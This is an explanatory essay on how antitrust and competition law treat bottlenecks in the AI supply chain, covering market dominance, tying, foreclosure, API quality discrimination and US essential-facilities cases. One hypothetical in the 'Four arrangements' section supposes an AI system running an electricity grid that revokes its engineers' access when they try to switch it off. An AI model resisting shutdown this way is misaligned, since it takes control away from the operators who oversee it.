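# AI Control of Bottleneck Infrastructure and the Lessons of Antitrust Law

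## What a bottleneck is and how AI can come to hold one

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, limits what firms may do to suppress competition. One of its oldest problems is the bottleneck, a service or facility that others need in order to operate and cannot readily replace. Suppose one railway company owns the only rail bridge into a city. Every other railway must cross that bridge to serve the city, because the traffic would never cover the cost of a second one. The owner can charge the other railways what it likes or turn their trains away, so it alone decides who runs a railway in that city.

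The same thing could happen in artificial intelligence. AI developers buy their chips and rent their data centres from a few suppliers, thousands of businesses build on the developers' models, and nearly everyone who sells an AI product needs another company's phone, browser or messaging service to reach the public. Courts and legislators developed their tools for dealing with bottlenecks in response to railways, telephone networks and desktop software, well before anyone sold access to a language model. Those tools rest on a few concepts that are easier to understand through the example of the bridge than through a data centre.

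### Markets and dominance

How much power the bridge gives its owner depends on what else could do the same job. If barges can carry the freight at about the same price, a railway that raises its toll too far will lose the traffic. Lawyers account for such substitutes by defining a market. The European Commission's *Antitrust procedures in abuse of dominance* (2021), a factsheet from the EU's chief competition enforcer, defines the product market as everything that consumers regard as a substitute, given its characteristics, price and intended use. It defines the geographic market as the area in which the conditions of competition are the same.

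A common test of a market's boundaries is whether a small, lasting price rise would drive away so many customers that it would be unprofitable. The test can mislead when the firm has already pushed its price up. If a bridge charges an extortionate toll, one more increase may send some shippers over a mountain road instead, which makes the road look like a competitor to the bridge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) call this mistake the "cellophane fallacy". It makes markets look wider, and firms weaker, than they are.

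After defining a market, regulators and courts ask whether a firm dominates it. The European Commission defines dominance as economic strength that lets a firm prevent effective competition and behave, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. American courts use the term monopoly power. *Monopoly Power* quotes the Supreme Court's 1956 description of it as "the power to control prices or exclude competition".

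Regulators and courts usually start with market share when assessing dominance. In the EU, a sustained share of 50% or more is by itself evidence of dominance, except in exceptional circumstances, and dominance is generally unlikely below 40%. American courts typically infer monopoly power from a share of at least 60% together with substantial barriers to entry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress. A firm with 55% of a market could therefore be considered dominant in the EU but fall short of the share that American courts typically require.

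Shares are only a guide, and several of the qualifications that the European Commission attaches to them bear on AI:

- A firm with less than 40% can still be dominant if customers generally depend on it, or if its competitors face serious limits on capacity.
- In fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles a high share may prove short-lived, although a high share that stays stable still counts as evidence.
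- Barriers to entry include economies of scale, preferential access to inputs, deep pockets, the ability to recruit and keep talent, and data that nobody else can replicate.
- A firm may be dominant while it is temporarily losing money, so an AI developer could not escape the label just by pointing to its losses.

The market need not be large, either. Article 102, the EU treaty's rule on dominant firms, applies only to dominance in a substantial part of the EU's internal market, but the EU courts have accepted a single port as enough.

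Dominance and control of a bottleneck overlap, but they are different. A firm with 70% of a market is probably dominant, even if unhappy customers can still go elsewhere at some cost and trouble. It is harder to determine whether its rivals can do without it, and some of the strongest legal duties depend on that.

### Holding power and abusing it

Neither US nor European law forbids dominance itself. A railway that built the only bridge because it was the first to see the need for one may keep the bridge and the profits. The US Supreme Court's *Grinnell* test, which *The Morality of Monopolization Law* quotes, requires both monopoly power and the wilful acquisition or maintenance of that power, as opposed to growth through a better product, business skill or historical accident. European law also lets a firm become dominant on its merits, but then gives it a "special responsibility" not to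 distort competition, so conduct that is harmless in a small firm can be unlawful in a dominant one.

The American rules come from the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, though the FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, one of two federal antitrust agencies) explains that the Supreme Court long ago interpreted the act as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, are almost always illegal. For most others, including exclusivity clauses and tying (supplying one product only to buyers who also take another), courts apply the "rule of reason", which means they consider the defendant's market power and the agreement's effect on competition. Section 2 prohibits monopolization, attempts to monopolize and conspiracies to monopolize, and it applies even to a firm that acts alone. If three railways owned the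 bridge together and agreed to keep out a fourth, the fourth could sue under Section 1, but it would have to rely on Section 2 if the bridge had a single owner that refused it access.

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position where the abuse may affect trade between member states. The European Commission first considers whether the firm is dominant, then whether its conduct distorts effective competition. If the firm claims an objective justification, the Commission assesses that last. The bridge owner, for example, might show that a rival's locomotives are too heavy for the bridge.

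Article 102 is broader than Section 2 in one respect. Both cover exclusionary conduct, which harms consumers by impeding rivals, but Article 102 also covers exploitative abuse, which harms consumers directly through unfair terms or excessive prices. An American monopolist that charges high prices for a rail crossing but lets every train use it therefore does not violate Section 2.

US and EU antitrust law differ more in enforcement than in wording. In the United States, the Department of Justice enforces the Sherman Act directly, and the FTC can challenge the same conduct under its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition". State attorneys general can also sue, but according to the FTC, businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits, and they can recover triple damages if they win. In the EU, the European Commission and the member states' competition authorities do most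 of the enforcement, though victims can claim compensation in national courts. The Commission can prohibit the conduct and fine the firm up to 10% of its overall annual turnover, or it can make the firm's promises legally binding without finding a violation. On 3 September 2026, the Commission adopted its first guidelines on exclusionary abuse. They do not bind national courts, and the EU courts may interpret Article 102 differently.

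### The layers of AI supply

An AI product depends on a chain of other products. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman trace this chain for ChatGPT as it stood in 2023. The user typed into an application, which called a model named GPT-4. The model ran in Microsoft's cloud, on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made. Narechania and Sitaraman divide the chain into four layers: hardware, cloud, models and applications. For questions of access, it helps to split it into six.

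Chips come first. Training and running a model both take enormous amounts of arithmetic, which specialised processors do far faster than ordinary ones. The next layer up is cloud computing, which consists of data centres full of these processors. The owners use them themselves or rent them out. Even the largest AI developers rent computing power. According to *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, OpenAI reportedly gets most of its computing power through long-term cloud contracts.

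The next layer is the model, which is costly to train on large bodies of data. How its developer makes it available matters a great deal for bottlenecks. The developer can publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that anyone can download a copy and run it on hardware they choose. Or it can keep the weights private and sell inference, which means running the trained model to produce answers or actions. Customers then reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one firm's software use another's service. Inference through an API is best treated as a separate layer because the supplier handles every request and can raise the price, change the model or close the account. When OpenAI altered the API for its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026).

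Assistants and agents are what most people think of as AI. An assistant answers questions, while an agent carries out tasks, such as booking a trip or fixing a program, by operating other software. The last layer is the channels through which these products reach users: phone operating systems, app stores, browsers, search engines, messaging services and office software. Most of these channels are older than the AI products that depend on them.

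Caffarra (2024), in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, describes the industry as a vertical stack, in which the output of one layer is the input to another. Competition at the top does not reduce power further down, because many competing start-ups may all need the same model. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, use as a benchmark a competitive chain in which every layer has several rivals and no firm operates on more than one layer. The industry is far from this benchmark. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and controls one of the two leading smartphone operating systems. But the benchmark is strict, since it excludes even integration that may benefit consumers. A firm that makes its own inputs gets them at cost instead of paying another firm's markup, and some of the saving may reach consumers.

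Concentration is high at the layers for which there are recent figures, but it takes different forms:

- In chips, *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of total AI computing power at more than 60%, with Google and Amazon accounting for most of the rest.
- In cloud computing, Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports shares of worldwide spending of 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google in the third quarter of 2026. Together that is 61%, against 62% a year earlier. Google took three points and Amazon lost three, so the order within the group is shifting while the group's total barely moves.
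- In models, Brookings cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models, the kind whose weights stay private, take about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue.

Of these figures, only Nvidia's looks like single-firm dominance, and it is just above the American guide of 60%. It measures a share of computing power, which may not match the market a court would define. It also counts chips that Google and Amazon designed, and if a court excluded those because other buyers could not readily get them, Nvidia's share would rise. No cloud company comes near 40%. European law does recognise collective dominance, where two or more firms hold a dominant position together, but three large shares are not enough to establish it. The European Commission also looks for links between the firms, or for tacit coordination that they can monitor and enforce. The figure for closed models combines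 several competing developers that sell in the same way, so it shows how much of the market depends on API access but very little about any one supplier's power. None of these figures shows whether a customer could switch, which requires evidence for each layer.

### Four arrangements

AI can come to be involved with a bottleneck in four ways, and they put quite different demands on the law.

A firm may use a bottleneck it already holds to shut out AI rivals. Meta, for example, closed its messaging service WhatsApp to competing AI chatbots, which led to an order under European competition law. In this case, the AI is an ordinary product that needs a route to customers, and the bottleneck is an ordinary platform.

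Alternatively, the firm's AI service may itself be the bottleneck. For example, a developer's model might be so far ahead of its rivals that legal-research companies cannot sell a usable product without it. The developer could then cut off their API access on the day it launches its own legal assistant.

A firm or public body may also let an AI system run a bottleneck on its behalf. For example, a port authority could let one decide which ships dock, in what order and at what charge. The port authority would then be the system's operator, meaning the company or public body that owns or runs an AI system and is legally responsible for it. Shipping lines would depend on the system's decisions even if nobody at the port had looked at them.

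In the remaining case, an AI system keeps control of a bottleneck against its operator's wishes. For example, the engineers of an electricity grid might try to switch off the AI system that balances supply and demand and find that it has revoked their access.

Antitrust law was built for firms, so it fits the WhatsApp and legal-research cases best. Section 2 applies to every "person" who monopolizes, which in practice usually means a company, and Article 102 applies to "undertakings", the EU's term for businesses. Both are written for a defendant that has a market position and is responsible for its own conduct. Fines and orders to share work only if the defendant has money to lose and the ability to comply. Meta and the imagined model developer have both. The port authority can still be sued, although a court would have to decide how to treat an exclusion that no employee chose. In the grid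 example, the operator is among those locked out, so an order to restore access would require it to do something it had already tried to do.

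## Why a firm would use a bottleneck to exclude rivals

Suppose a company owns the only rail bridge into a city. If it can earn as much from tolls as it would from a monopoly on trains, it has no reason to exclude other railways, and a court that finds it turning trains away should look for a more innocent explanation. How suspicious the law should be of bottleneck owners depends largely on how often charging rivals for access is as profitable as a monopoly would be.

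American courts long treated tying harshly because they believed in leverage, the use of power over one product to gain an advantage in another market. From the 1950s, scholars associated with the University of Chicago argued that a monopolist gains nothing this way. *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1989) traces their argument to the economist Aaron Director's teaching and says it had a tremendous impact on lawyers and economists.

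### The single monopoly profit

Suppose buyers will pay up to 100 for a system made up of a bottleneck product, which costs its owner nothing to supply, and an add-on that any firm can make for 20. Competition keeps the price of the add-on at 20, so the owner can charge 80 for the bottleneck, all of it profit. Now suppose the owner sells the bottleneck only as part of the complete system. Buyers still pay no more than 100, and the owner has to spend 20 making the add-on, so it again earns 80. The system yields only one monopoly profit, which the owner was already collecting through the price of the bottleneck.

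The legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Whinston quotes, made the same point in 1976 about computers and punch cards. A customer will pay $1 for a computation that takes one second of machine time and ten cards, and cards sell for 1 cent each. The computer's owner can charge 90 cents for the machine time and let the customer buy cards anywhere. If the owner instead requires the customer to buy its cards at 10 cents each, the cards take up the whole dollar, and the owner has to provide the machine time for free.

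The argument implies that a bottleneck owner should welcome good rivals. If another firm invents an add-on that makes the system worth 110 and still costs 20, the owner can raise the price of the bottleneck to as much as 90 and capture the value of an improvement it didn't make. Whinston proved more generally that if every use of the add-on requires the bottleneck, and buyers use the two in fixed proportions, the owner never gains by tying them to drive out a competitor. It can always do at least as well by selling its own add-on at cost and taking its whole margin on the bottleneck, because it then profits from every system sold, whoever makes the add-on.

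On this view, a monopolist that ties must have some other motive. It may save money by producing the two products together, or want to protect its reputation from shoddy add-ons. It may also use the add-on as a meter. Heavy users of a computer use more punch cards, so a markup on cards makes them pay more for the machine than light users do.

Elhauge (2010), a law professor who defends stricter rules on tying, calls the single-profit theory an impossibility theorem. It shows that leverage cannot be profitable when three conditions hold: the owner is free to charge what the bottleneck is worth, nobody wants the add-on by itself, and the firms that make add-ons never become a threat to the bottleneck. Any of these conditions can fail, and exclusion can then be profitable.

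### Where the argument breaks down

Suppose a regulator caps the price of access to the bottleneck at 10 but leaves the price of complete systems alone. If the owner sells access to competing add-on makers, they pay 10 for it, spend 20 on the add-on and sell systems at 30. The owner earns 10 per system. If it shuts them out and sells the system itself at 100, it earns 80 after spending 20 on the add-on. The cap therefore gives the owner a reason to exclude rivals that it did not have before, because doing so now earns it 70 more on each sale.

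Foreclosure is conduct that denies rivals the inputs or customers they need to compete, or makes them costly to obtain. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) describes it as a familiar problem in regulated industries, where a firm that cannot make money on its bottleneck will try to make it in an adjacent market, and can do so only by foreclosing access. The firm need not refuse access outright, since regulated access prices may lead it to delay connecting its rivals or to give them a poor connection. A rule that keeps the price of access low therefore also has to ensure that access is prompt and of good quality.

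The Chicago argument also fails when the add-on has buyers of its own. Whinston's example is spare parts, since people who already have a machine may need a new part without needing a new machine. Suppose 100 buyers want the whole system, and another 50 want only the add-on and would pay up to 60 for it. The owner makes an add-on, and one rival makes a slightly better one, which it can sell for 25 at a profit of 5. With all 150 buyers, the rival makes 750, which covers its fixed costs of 500. If the owner ties, the rival loses the 100 system buyers, makes only 250 from the rest and closes. The owner still earns 80 on each system, and it can now charge the other 50 buyers 60 for an add-on that costs 20, for an extra profit of 2,000.

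That example depends heavily on the fixed costs. The Chicago critics had assumed that many firms made the add-on and that each could make it as cheaply on a small scale as on a large one. A tie could not drive such firms out, so the critics' models ruled out the exclusion that worried courts. Whinston added fixed costs, which the rival could recover only by selling in volume.

Whinston found a further exception that probably matters more for AI, where most bottlenecks have some substitute. For example, an inferior alternative to the bottleneck might be sold at cost, assumed here to be zero, and make a system worth 70 instead of 100. Buyers who pair it with an add-on priced at 20 gain 50, so the owner can charge only 30 for the bottleneck. If the independent add-on makers disappear, the alternative is useless because buyers have nothing to pair it with. The owner can then sell complete systems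 at 100 and earn 80 after the add-on's cost of 20.

A leading AI model is often a bottleneck of this kind, because it is better than older or freely downloadable models but those models still work. Suppose independent firms make legal-research software that can run on either the leading model or a weaker one. If the leading developer ties its model to its own legal assistant, the independent firms lose the leading model's customers. If they cannot survive on the weaker model's customers alone, those customers lose the software that made the weaker model worth using.

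Such a tie deters rivals more if the monopolist cannot easily undo it. In several of Whinston's models, tying excludes a rival only when the monopolist has committed to it in advance. The usual way to commit is through product design, either by building two components into one or by making the connections between them incompatible with other firms' products. IBM's competitors alleged that it put extra memory into its central processors to stop customers from buying memory elsewhere, and that it tried to make its interfaces incompatible with theirs.

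The remaining condition fails when the maker of an add-on could grow into a rival for the bottleneck itself. *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) models this over two periods. In the first, a newcomer can make only the add-on. In the second, it can also build its own version of the bottleneck. Suppose each product costs the newcomer 40 to develop, and it expects to earn 30 in the first period and 60 in the second. Its total earnings of 90 would exceed its costs of 80, so it enters. If the monopolist ties in the first period, the newcomer loses the 30, and the remaining 60 does not cover its costs, so it never enters. Tying may reduce the monopolist's profit in the first period, since the newcomer's add-on might have made the monopolist's own product more valuable, but it preserves the monopoly in the second.

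According to Waldman, this reasoning in some sense formalises the US Justice Department's case against Microsoft over the Netscape browser. The browser ran on Windows and made Windows more useful, so on the Chicago argument Microsoft should have welcomed it. But software developers might have started writing programs for the browser instead of for Windows, which would have given customers less reason to buy Windows. An AI developer might see a popular coding tool in the same way. The tool's maker is a good customer today, but it is also gaining users, revenue and data that it could use to train its own model.

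*How Economics Can Improve Antitrust Doctrine towards Tie-In Sales* (Carlton and Waldman, 2005) adds a case in which the owner of a completely essential bottleneck still has a reason to tie. If customers dislike switching, whoever sells them the add-on will probably sell them the later upgrade too. The monopolist may therefore tie to get the upgrade revenue, even if a rival's add-on is better. It no longer has this reason to tie if it can later charge customers extra for using a rival's upgrade, because it can collect the money that way.

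These exceptions show that exclusion can be profitable, but not that it is common or always harmful. In Whinston's models, exclusion often raises every price, but its effect on total welfare is uncertain. Carlton and Waldman, who invented two of the exceptions, want courts to use economic theory mainly to dismiss cases with no plausible route to harm, and to be very cautious with the rest. They doubt that judges or economists can measure the harms and benefits reliably. That doubt is reasonable, but it is a weaker defense of the old presumption that a monopolist has no motive to exclude rivals, because the presumption holds only under demanding conditions, which a court can check.

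### Raising rivals' costs

A bottleneck owner can profit by raising its rivals' costs even if they stay in business. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm cuts its prices to drive a competitor out and hopes to recover its losses afterwards. A large predator loses money faster than its smaller victim and may never recover it. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can gain immediately, because those rivals produce less and it can then raise its price or take over their customers.

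Suppose a firm with half the market sells 100 units at 10 each. Its average cost is 6, so it earns 400. It then gets a standards body to adopt a rule that raises its own cost per unit by 1 and its smaller rivals' by 3. The rivals cut back, and the price at which the firm can still sell 100 units rises to about 12, so its profit rises to about 500. Salop and Scheffman's condition for a profitable strategy is that, at the firm's original output, the price it can get must rise by more than its average cost.

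For small changes, the rise in price equals the increase in the rivals' marginal cost divided by

1 + ε / [(1 − σ) · εs]

When the price rises by 1%, buyers cut their purchases by ε% and rivals expand their output by εs%; σ is the firm's market share. With ε at 0.5, εs at 2 and σ at one half, the divisor is 1.5, so an extra cost of 3 raises the price by 2. The strategy is most profitable when buyers have no alternative. If they would stop buying rather than pay more, the price cannot rise and the firm has raised its own costs without gaining anything.

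A bottleneck makes all this easier because its owner directly sets a cost that its rivals pay. The examples in *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) include Standard Oil and AT&T. Standard Oil allegedly charged rivals more to move their oil through its pipelines while cutting the price of its own refined products. AT&T owned local telephone networks that competing long-distance companies had to use. It was held liable for denying those companies equal access, but not for predatory pricing.

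Salop and Scheffman accept the Chicago argument that a monopolist supplier has no need to squeeze its customers if they use its product in fixed proportions and can produce as cheaply on any scale, but they add that few industries meet these conditions. Raising rivals' costs generally raises prices, so a court often need not weigh low prices now against a monopoly later, as it must with predatory pricing. But their 1986 paper includes cases in which the price falls, because the strategy changes how readily rivals respond to price as well as how much they produce.

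Poor service can exclude a rival just as a high price can. If an AI provider answers a rival's requests slowly, the rival must either spend money to work around the delay or sell a worse product. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, expect exclusion in AI to usually take this form. A provider can vary the speed, the error rate, the amount of text a model will accept at once and the features it offers without changing its published price. Outsiders can hardly see who gets priority, and the provider can usually cite a capacity shortage or safety as the reason for the poor service.

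### A model of an AI provider that competes with its customers

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, a working paper from April 2026 with the same main title, turns this idea into a formal model. One provider sells inference through an API to independent developers, and it also offers an application that competes with theirs. It chooses an API price, a quality of inference for its own application and a quality for everyone else's. Consumers then pick one application or none. The symbols are:

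- qU is the quality of inference that the provider gives its own application, and q is the quality it gives each rival, both on a scale from 0 to 1.
- α is the share of an application's overall quality that comes from inference. The rest comes from the developer's own work.
- sU is the provider's share of consumers, and s is the share of each rival.
- m is the provider's profit margin on each user of its own application.
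- γ measures how quickly the cost of inference rises with its quality.
- p is the price that a rival pays for access to the API.
- ρ is the probability that a rival is in the market and using this provider.
- η is the percentage by which ρ rises when q rises by 1%. It is high if rivals leave readily when quality falls.

The provider improves its own application until a little more quality costs as much as it brings in. Better inference attracts users in proportion to α·sU·(1 − sU), each worth m, while the marginal cost of quality is γ·qU. Its best choice is therefore

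qU = α·m·sU·(1 − sU) / γ

For rivals, there are two costs to weigh. Better inference for them costs money to supply, and it also draws users away from the provider's own application, which loses it α·m·sU·s. Against this, better quality keeps more rivals on the API, and that is worth p·ρ·η/q. The provider's best choice for them satisfies

γ·q = p·ρ·η/q − α·m·sU·s

Subtracting the second from the first gives the quality gap:

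qU − q = (1/γ) · {α·m·sU·[(1 − sU) + s] − p·ρ·η/q}

The first part inside the curly brackets is what the provider gains in its own application by treating rivals worse, and the second is the API revenue it loses as rivals leave. The provider discriminates when the gain is larger than the loss.

To see the sizes involved, hold the market shares fixed. Let γ be 1, α 0.6, sU 0.3 and s 0.2. With two rivals, that leaves 30% of consumers who use no application at all. The model's own pricing rule sets the margin at 1/(1 − sU), so m is 1.43. The provider then gives itself a quality of 0.18. What rivals get depends on the value of p·ρ·η:

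| p·ρ·η | Quality for the provider | Quality for rivals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.042 | 0.18 | 0.18 | none |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.118 | 0.062 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.078 | 0.102 |

Besanson's baseline values for p, ρ and η are 0.15, 0.5 and 0.5. Their product is 0.0375, which would give a gap of only about 0.01 in this example.

The table shows why expensive API access reduces discrimination. The more each rival pays, the more revenue the provider loses when one leaves, so a provider that charges almost nothing has little to lose by treating rivals badly. The price cap discussed earlier creates the same incentive, except that there the provider refuses access instead of degrading it. A regulator that forced down API prices without monitoring quality could widen the gap.

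Being able to leave easily protects rivals in a similar way. If a small drop in quality sends them to another provider, the original provider loses more in fees than it gains from extra users. Software that lets a developer switch easily between models should therefore protect the developer even if it never switches. A provider that depends on revenue from its API also has good reason to treat rivals well. Besanson estimates a gap of only about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer chatbot, because roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses and API customers. Besanson is more wary of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which competes with other tools built on the same API, but found no public evidence that Anthropic favoured it.

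Leaving may also become harder over time. In a two-period version of the model, developers pay to build their products around the API and would have to pay again to move. The provider offers everyone equal quality until they have committed, then lowers the quality it gives rivals to the minimum that will keep them from leaving. Developers who foresee this may never build on the API, so some good products never appear. Those who stay have less reason to improve their products, since each improvement wins fewer users when the underlying inference is poor.

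The pattern is hard to recognise in practice. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to other models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that a capacity shortage or a change in what customers were asking for could look the same from outside as a deliberate transfer.

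### Biased routing and restricted models

An assistant that carries out tasks has to choose which services to use. When asked to book a hotel, it can use its provider's own travel service or another company's. If the provider earns 8 on a booking through its own service and a fee of 2 on a booking through the other, it gains 6 for each booking it diverts to itself, as long as the user does not notice a worse result and leave. In Besanson's model, the provider favours its own services more when its margin on them is higher, when users are less attentive and when the assistant's choices are harder to check afterwards.

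Major airlines did much the same when they owned the computer systems through which travel agents booked flights. According to Rey and Tirole, smaller airlines were seen as paying a high price for access and getting poor positions on the screen, which mattered because most agents did not look far down the list. Travel agents could still scroll down to find a cheaper flight, but an AI assistant may return a single booking, leaving the user nothing to compare it with.

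A provider can also keep its best model for chosen partners and sell everyone else a weaker one. Besanson describes this policy with two numbers. The tier gap, τ, is the difference in capability between the two models divided by the better model's capability, so models that score 80 and 60 on the same test have a tier gap of 0.25. Exclusivity, κ, is the fraction of paying customers who cannot get the better model. Besanson argues that the gain from exclusion rises with either number as long as the other is above zero. The main example is Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, for which Besanson puts κ at about 0.95.

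This is the least convincing part of Besanson's model. The proof that greater exclusivity raises profit includes the gain from users who move to the provider's own product, but omits the fees that excluded customers would have paid for the better model. Those fees may be large if the provider locks out 95% of its customers. Besanson also argues that the advantage lasts as long as the provider withholds the model, which assumes that no competitor releases one as good. And a provider may have a good reason to restrict a model that could do serious damage if misused. Besanson accepts that a restricted release can then leave society better off, even if it hurts the provider's rivals.

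### How far to trust the model

The model has only one provider. Besanson acknowledges that three large companies were selling inference to businesses in April 2026, but considers the simplification fair for customers who have built deeply around one of them. Developers who can move to another provider appear only through η, which does not distinguish them from those who go out of business. The model cannot represent how providers would react to one another, such as whether one would improve its API to attract developers whom another had mistreated.

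The model also simplifies the API price by having each rival pay the same fee however many users it serves, whereas actual providers charge largely by usage. With usage charges, the provider still earns some revenue when a consumer chooses a rival's application, so it has less incentive to degrade the rival's service. The formula therefore probably overstates the problem for providers that charge this way.

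The numbers deserve even less weight than the mechanism. Besanson estimates none of the parameters statistically. Some come from public figures such as user counts, while others, including α, γ and η, are judgments. The paper presents its ranking of companies as illustrative. Even so, some of the results do not follow from the inputs. Besanson reports an implied gap of about 0.27 for Google, using an α of 0.80, a margin of 0.40 and a γ of 1. The gap can never exceed qU, and with those values qU cannot exceed 0.08 whatever Google's market share. The reported gap for OpenAI is 0.20, but its inputs allow at most about 0.09. Besanson also says the ranking depends heavily on a score for how many other products each company controls, but that score does not appear in the formula for the gap.

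Better evidence would require measurement. Besanson found no systematic public data on quality gaps as of April 2026 and proposes sending identical requests through a provider's own application and through its API, at the same time of day and over several months. If the provider's own application were faster, that might not mean the provider had slowed its rivals down. The application could also be faster because it runs in the same building as the model or reuses stored results.

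## The duty to share an essential facility in American law

The rail bridge has a real counterpart in St. Louis. By the early twentieth century, a group of railroads jointly owned the facilities that trains needed to cross the Mississippi there, so other railroads could cross only on the group's terms. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the US Supreme Court held that this combination violated the Sherman Act. The Court could have broken up the group, but according to *Competition and Monopoly*, a 2008 report that the Justice Department withdrew the following year, it let the group continue if it admitted other railroads or charged them fees that put them on nearly the same footing as its members.

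Lower courts later built the essential facilities doctrine on that order. An essential facility is a bottleneck that a dominant firm may have to share with its rivals. This duty is an exception to the general rule in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), where the Supreme Court held that a private business may choose whom it deals with, "in the absence of any purpose to create or maintain a monopoly". Most later cases concern how much of that freedom a monopolist loses.

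### Shared facilities and single owners

The Associated Press was a cooperative through which more than a thousand newspapers shared news. Its bylaws let members make it very hard for their local competitors to join. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that these bylaws restrained trade. It upheld an order that forbade the cooperative to consider whether an applicant would compete with an existing member.

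Both cases involved competitors acting together, which makes them easier than cases against a single owner. Courts are more suspicious of agreements between competitors than of a company acting alone. A group that shares a facility also has terms for its members already, and a court can extend those terms to an outsider. If one company owns the facility and has never shared it, the court has no existing terms to extend.

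*Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) involved a single owner. Otter Tail sold electricity to households in many small towns and owned most of the transmission lines in the area. When some of the towns decided to run their own electricity systems, Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power they had bought elsewhere. It argued that it needed the lines for its own customers. The Supreme Court found no engineering obstacle and concluded that Otter Tail had refused only in order to protect its monopoly. The Court upheld an order requiring the company to supply the towns and carry their power.

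### MCI and the four elements

The doctrine took its usual form in a dispute over long-distance telephone service. MCI built microwave towers to carry calls between cities but needed AT&T's local wires to reach customers at either end. AT&T agreed to connect private lines between two fixed points, but not services that had to pass through its local switches.

In December 1973, a federal court ordered AT&T to make the connections, and it did. An appeals court lifted the order on 15 April 1974, and the next day AT&T told its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers on 24 hours' notice. A week later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, ordered AT&T to provide the connections, and AT&T complied within ten days.

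A jury found for MCI on ten of fifteen charges and awarded $600 million, which the trial court tripled to $1.8 billion, as the law requires. On appeal, Judge Cudahy (1983), in *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co*, upheld the finding that AT&T had unlawfully refused the connections, but the appeals court rejected some of the jury's other findings and ordered a new trial on damages. By then AT&T had agreed, in a separate government case, to give up its local telephone companies.

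Cudahy listed four elements that a plaintiff must prove, and courts still use the list:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility. AT&T had complete control of the local networks that MCI needed. Where control is less obvious, the plaintiff has to define a market and show what customers could use instead.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate the facility. The evidence is mostly about cost. A second local network would have needed millions of miles of cable, and no regulator would have authorised such waste. In a later case about a basketball arena, the same appeals court asked whether building another would cost too much for the size of the deal at stake.
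3. The owner denied the competitor use of the facility. AT&T never disputed this. Proof is harder when the owner offers access at a high price or provides it badly, because the cases give little guidance on when poor terms amount to a denial.
4. The owner could feasibly have provided access. AT&T showed no business or technical reason for refusing, and it had already made the same connections under court order. Cudahy noted that an owner may refuse access if it has too little space or if the applicant is financially unsound.

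AT&T's main defence was that it had believed the FCC did not require these connections. The trial judge told the jury that this belief, if genuine, would excuse the refusal. But MCI had obtained internal documents in which AT&T staff proposed "buying time" through "delaying tactics", and the jury found against AT&T. The fourth element therefore depends on the owner's motive as well as on engineering. Erik Hovenkamp's *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022) notes that most courts treat access as feasible if the owner had no valid business purpose for refusing it.

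### Aspen Skiing and the sacrifice of profit

In *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985), the Supreme Court found a similar duty on different grounds. Aspen Skiing owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with Highlands, which owned the fourth. Aspen Skiing repeatedly demanded a larger share of the proceeds and ended the arrangement when Highlands resisted. Highlands then tried to assemble its own four-mountain package and in effect offered to buy Aspen Skiing's tickets at full retail price, but Aspen Skiing refused to sell even at that price.

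The Court upheld a jury verdict for Highlands, worth $7.5 million after trebling. The defendant had given up money by refusing full price for something it sold to the public every day, and the jury could infer that it expected to gain more later by weakening its only local rival. The appeals court had also relied on the essential facilities doctrine, but the Supreme Court declined to consider it.

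A plaintiff relying on *MCI* must prove facts about the facility, such as the cost of building another, while one relying on *Aspen Skiing* must prove facts about the defendant's behaviour, most importantly that the refusal cost the defendant money.

### Trinko

Nineteen years later, the Supreme Court made both routes much harder. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to rivals at cost-based rates. In late 1999, rivals complained that Verizon was leaving many of their customers' orders unfilled. After the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and New York regulators investigated, Verizon agreed to pay $3 million to the US Treasury and became liable to its rivals for another $10 million. The day after the FCC settlement, a New York law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T sued Verizon on behalf of AT&T's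 customers. It alleged that Verizon had served its rivals badly to discourage people from switching to them.

The Supreme Court (2004) ruled for Verizon in *Verizon v. Trinko* and gave three reasons for caution about forced sharing:

- A firm that has to share what it builds has less reason to build it, and a rival that can use someone else's facility has less reason to build its own.
- Judges would have to set the price, the quantity and the other terms of access, a job for which they are poorly suited.
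- Competitors who have to negotiate with each other may end up colluding.

The Court also feared that judges would mistakenly find exclusion. Verizon and its rivals dealt with each other constantly over technical matters, and Verizon might fill a rival's order late for reasons unrelated to excluding it. The Court agreed with the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda that judges should not impose a duty to deal that they cannot explain or properly supervise.

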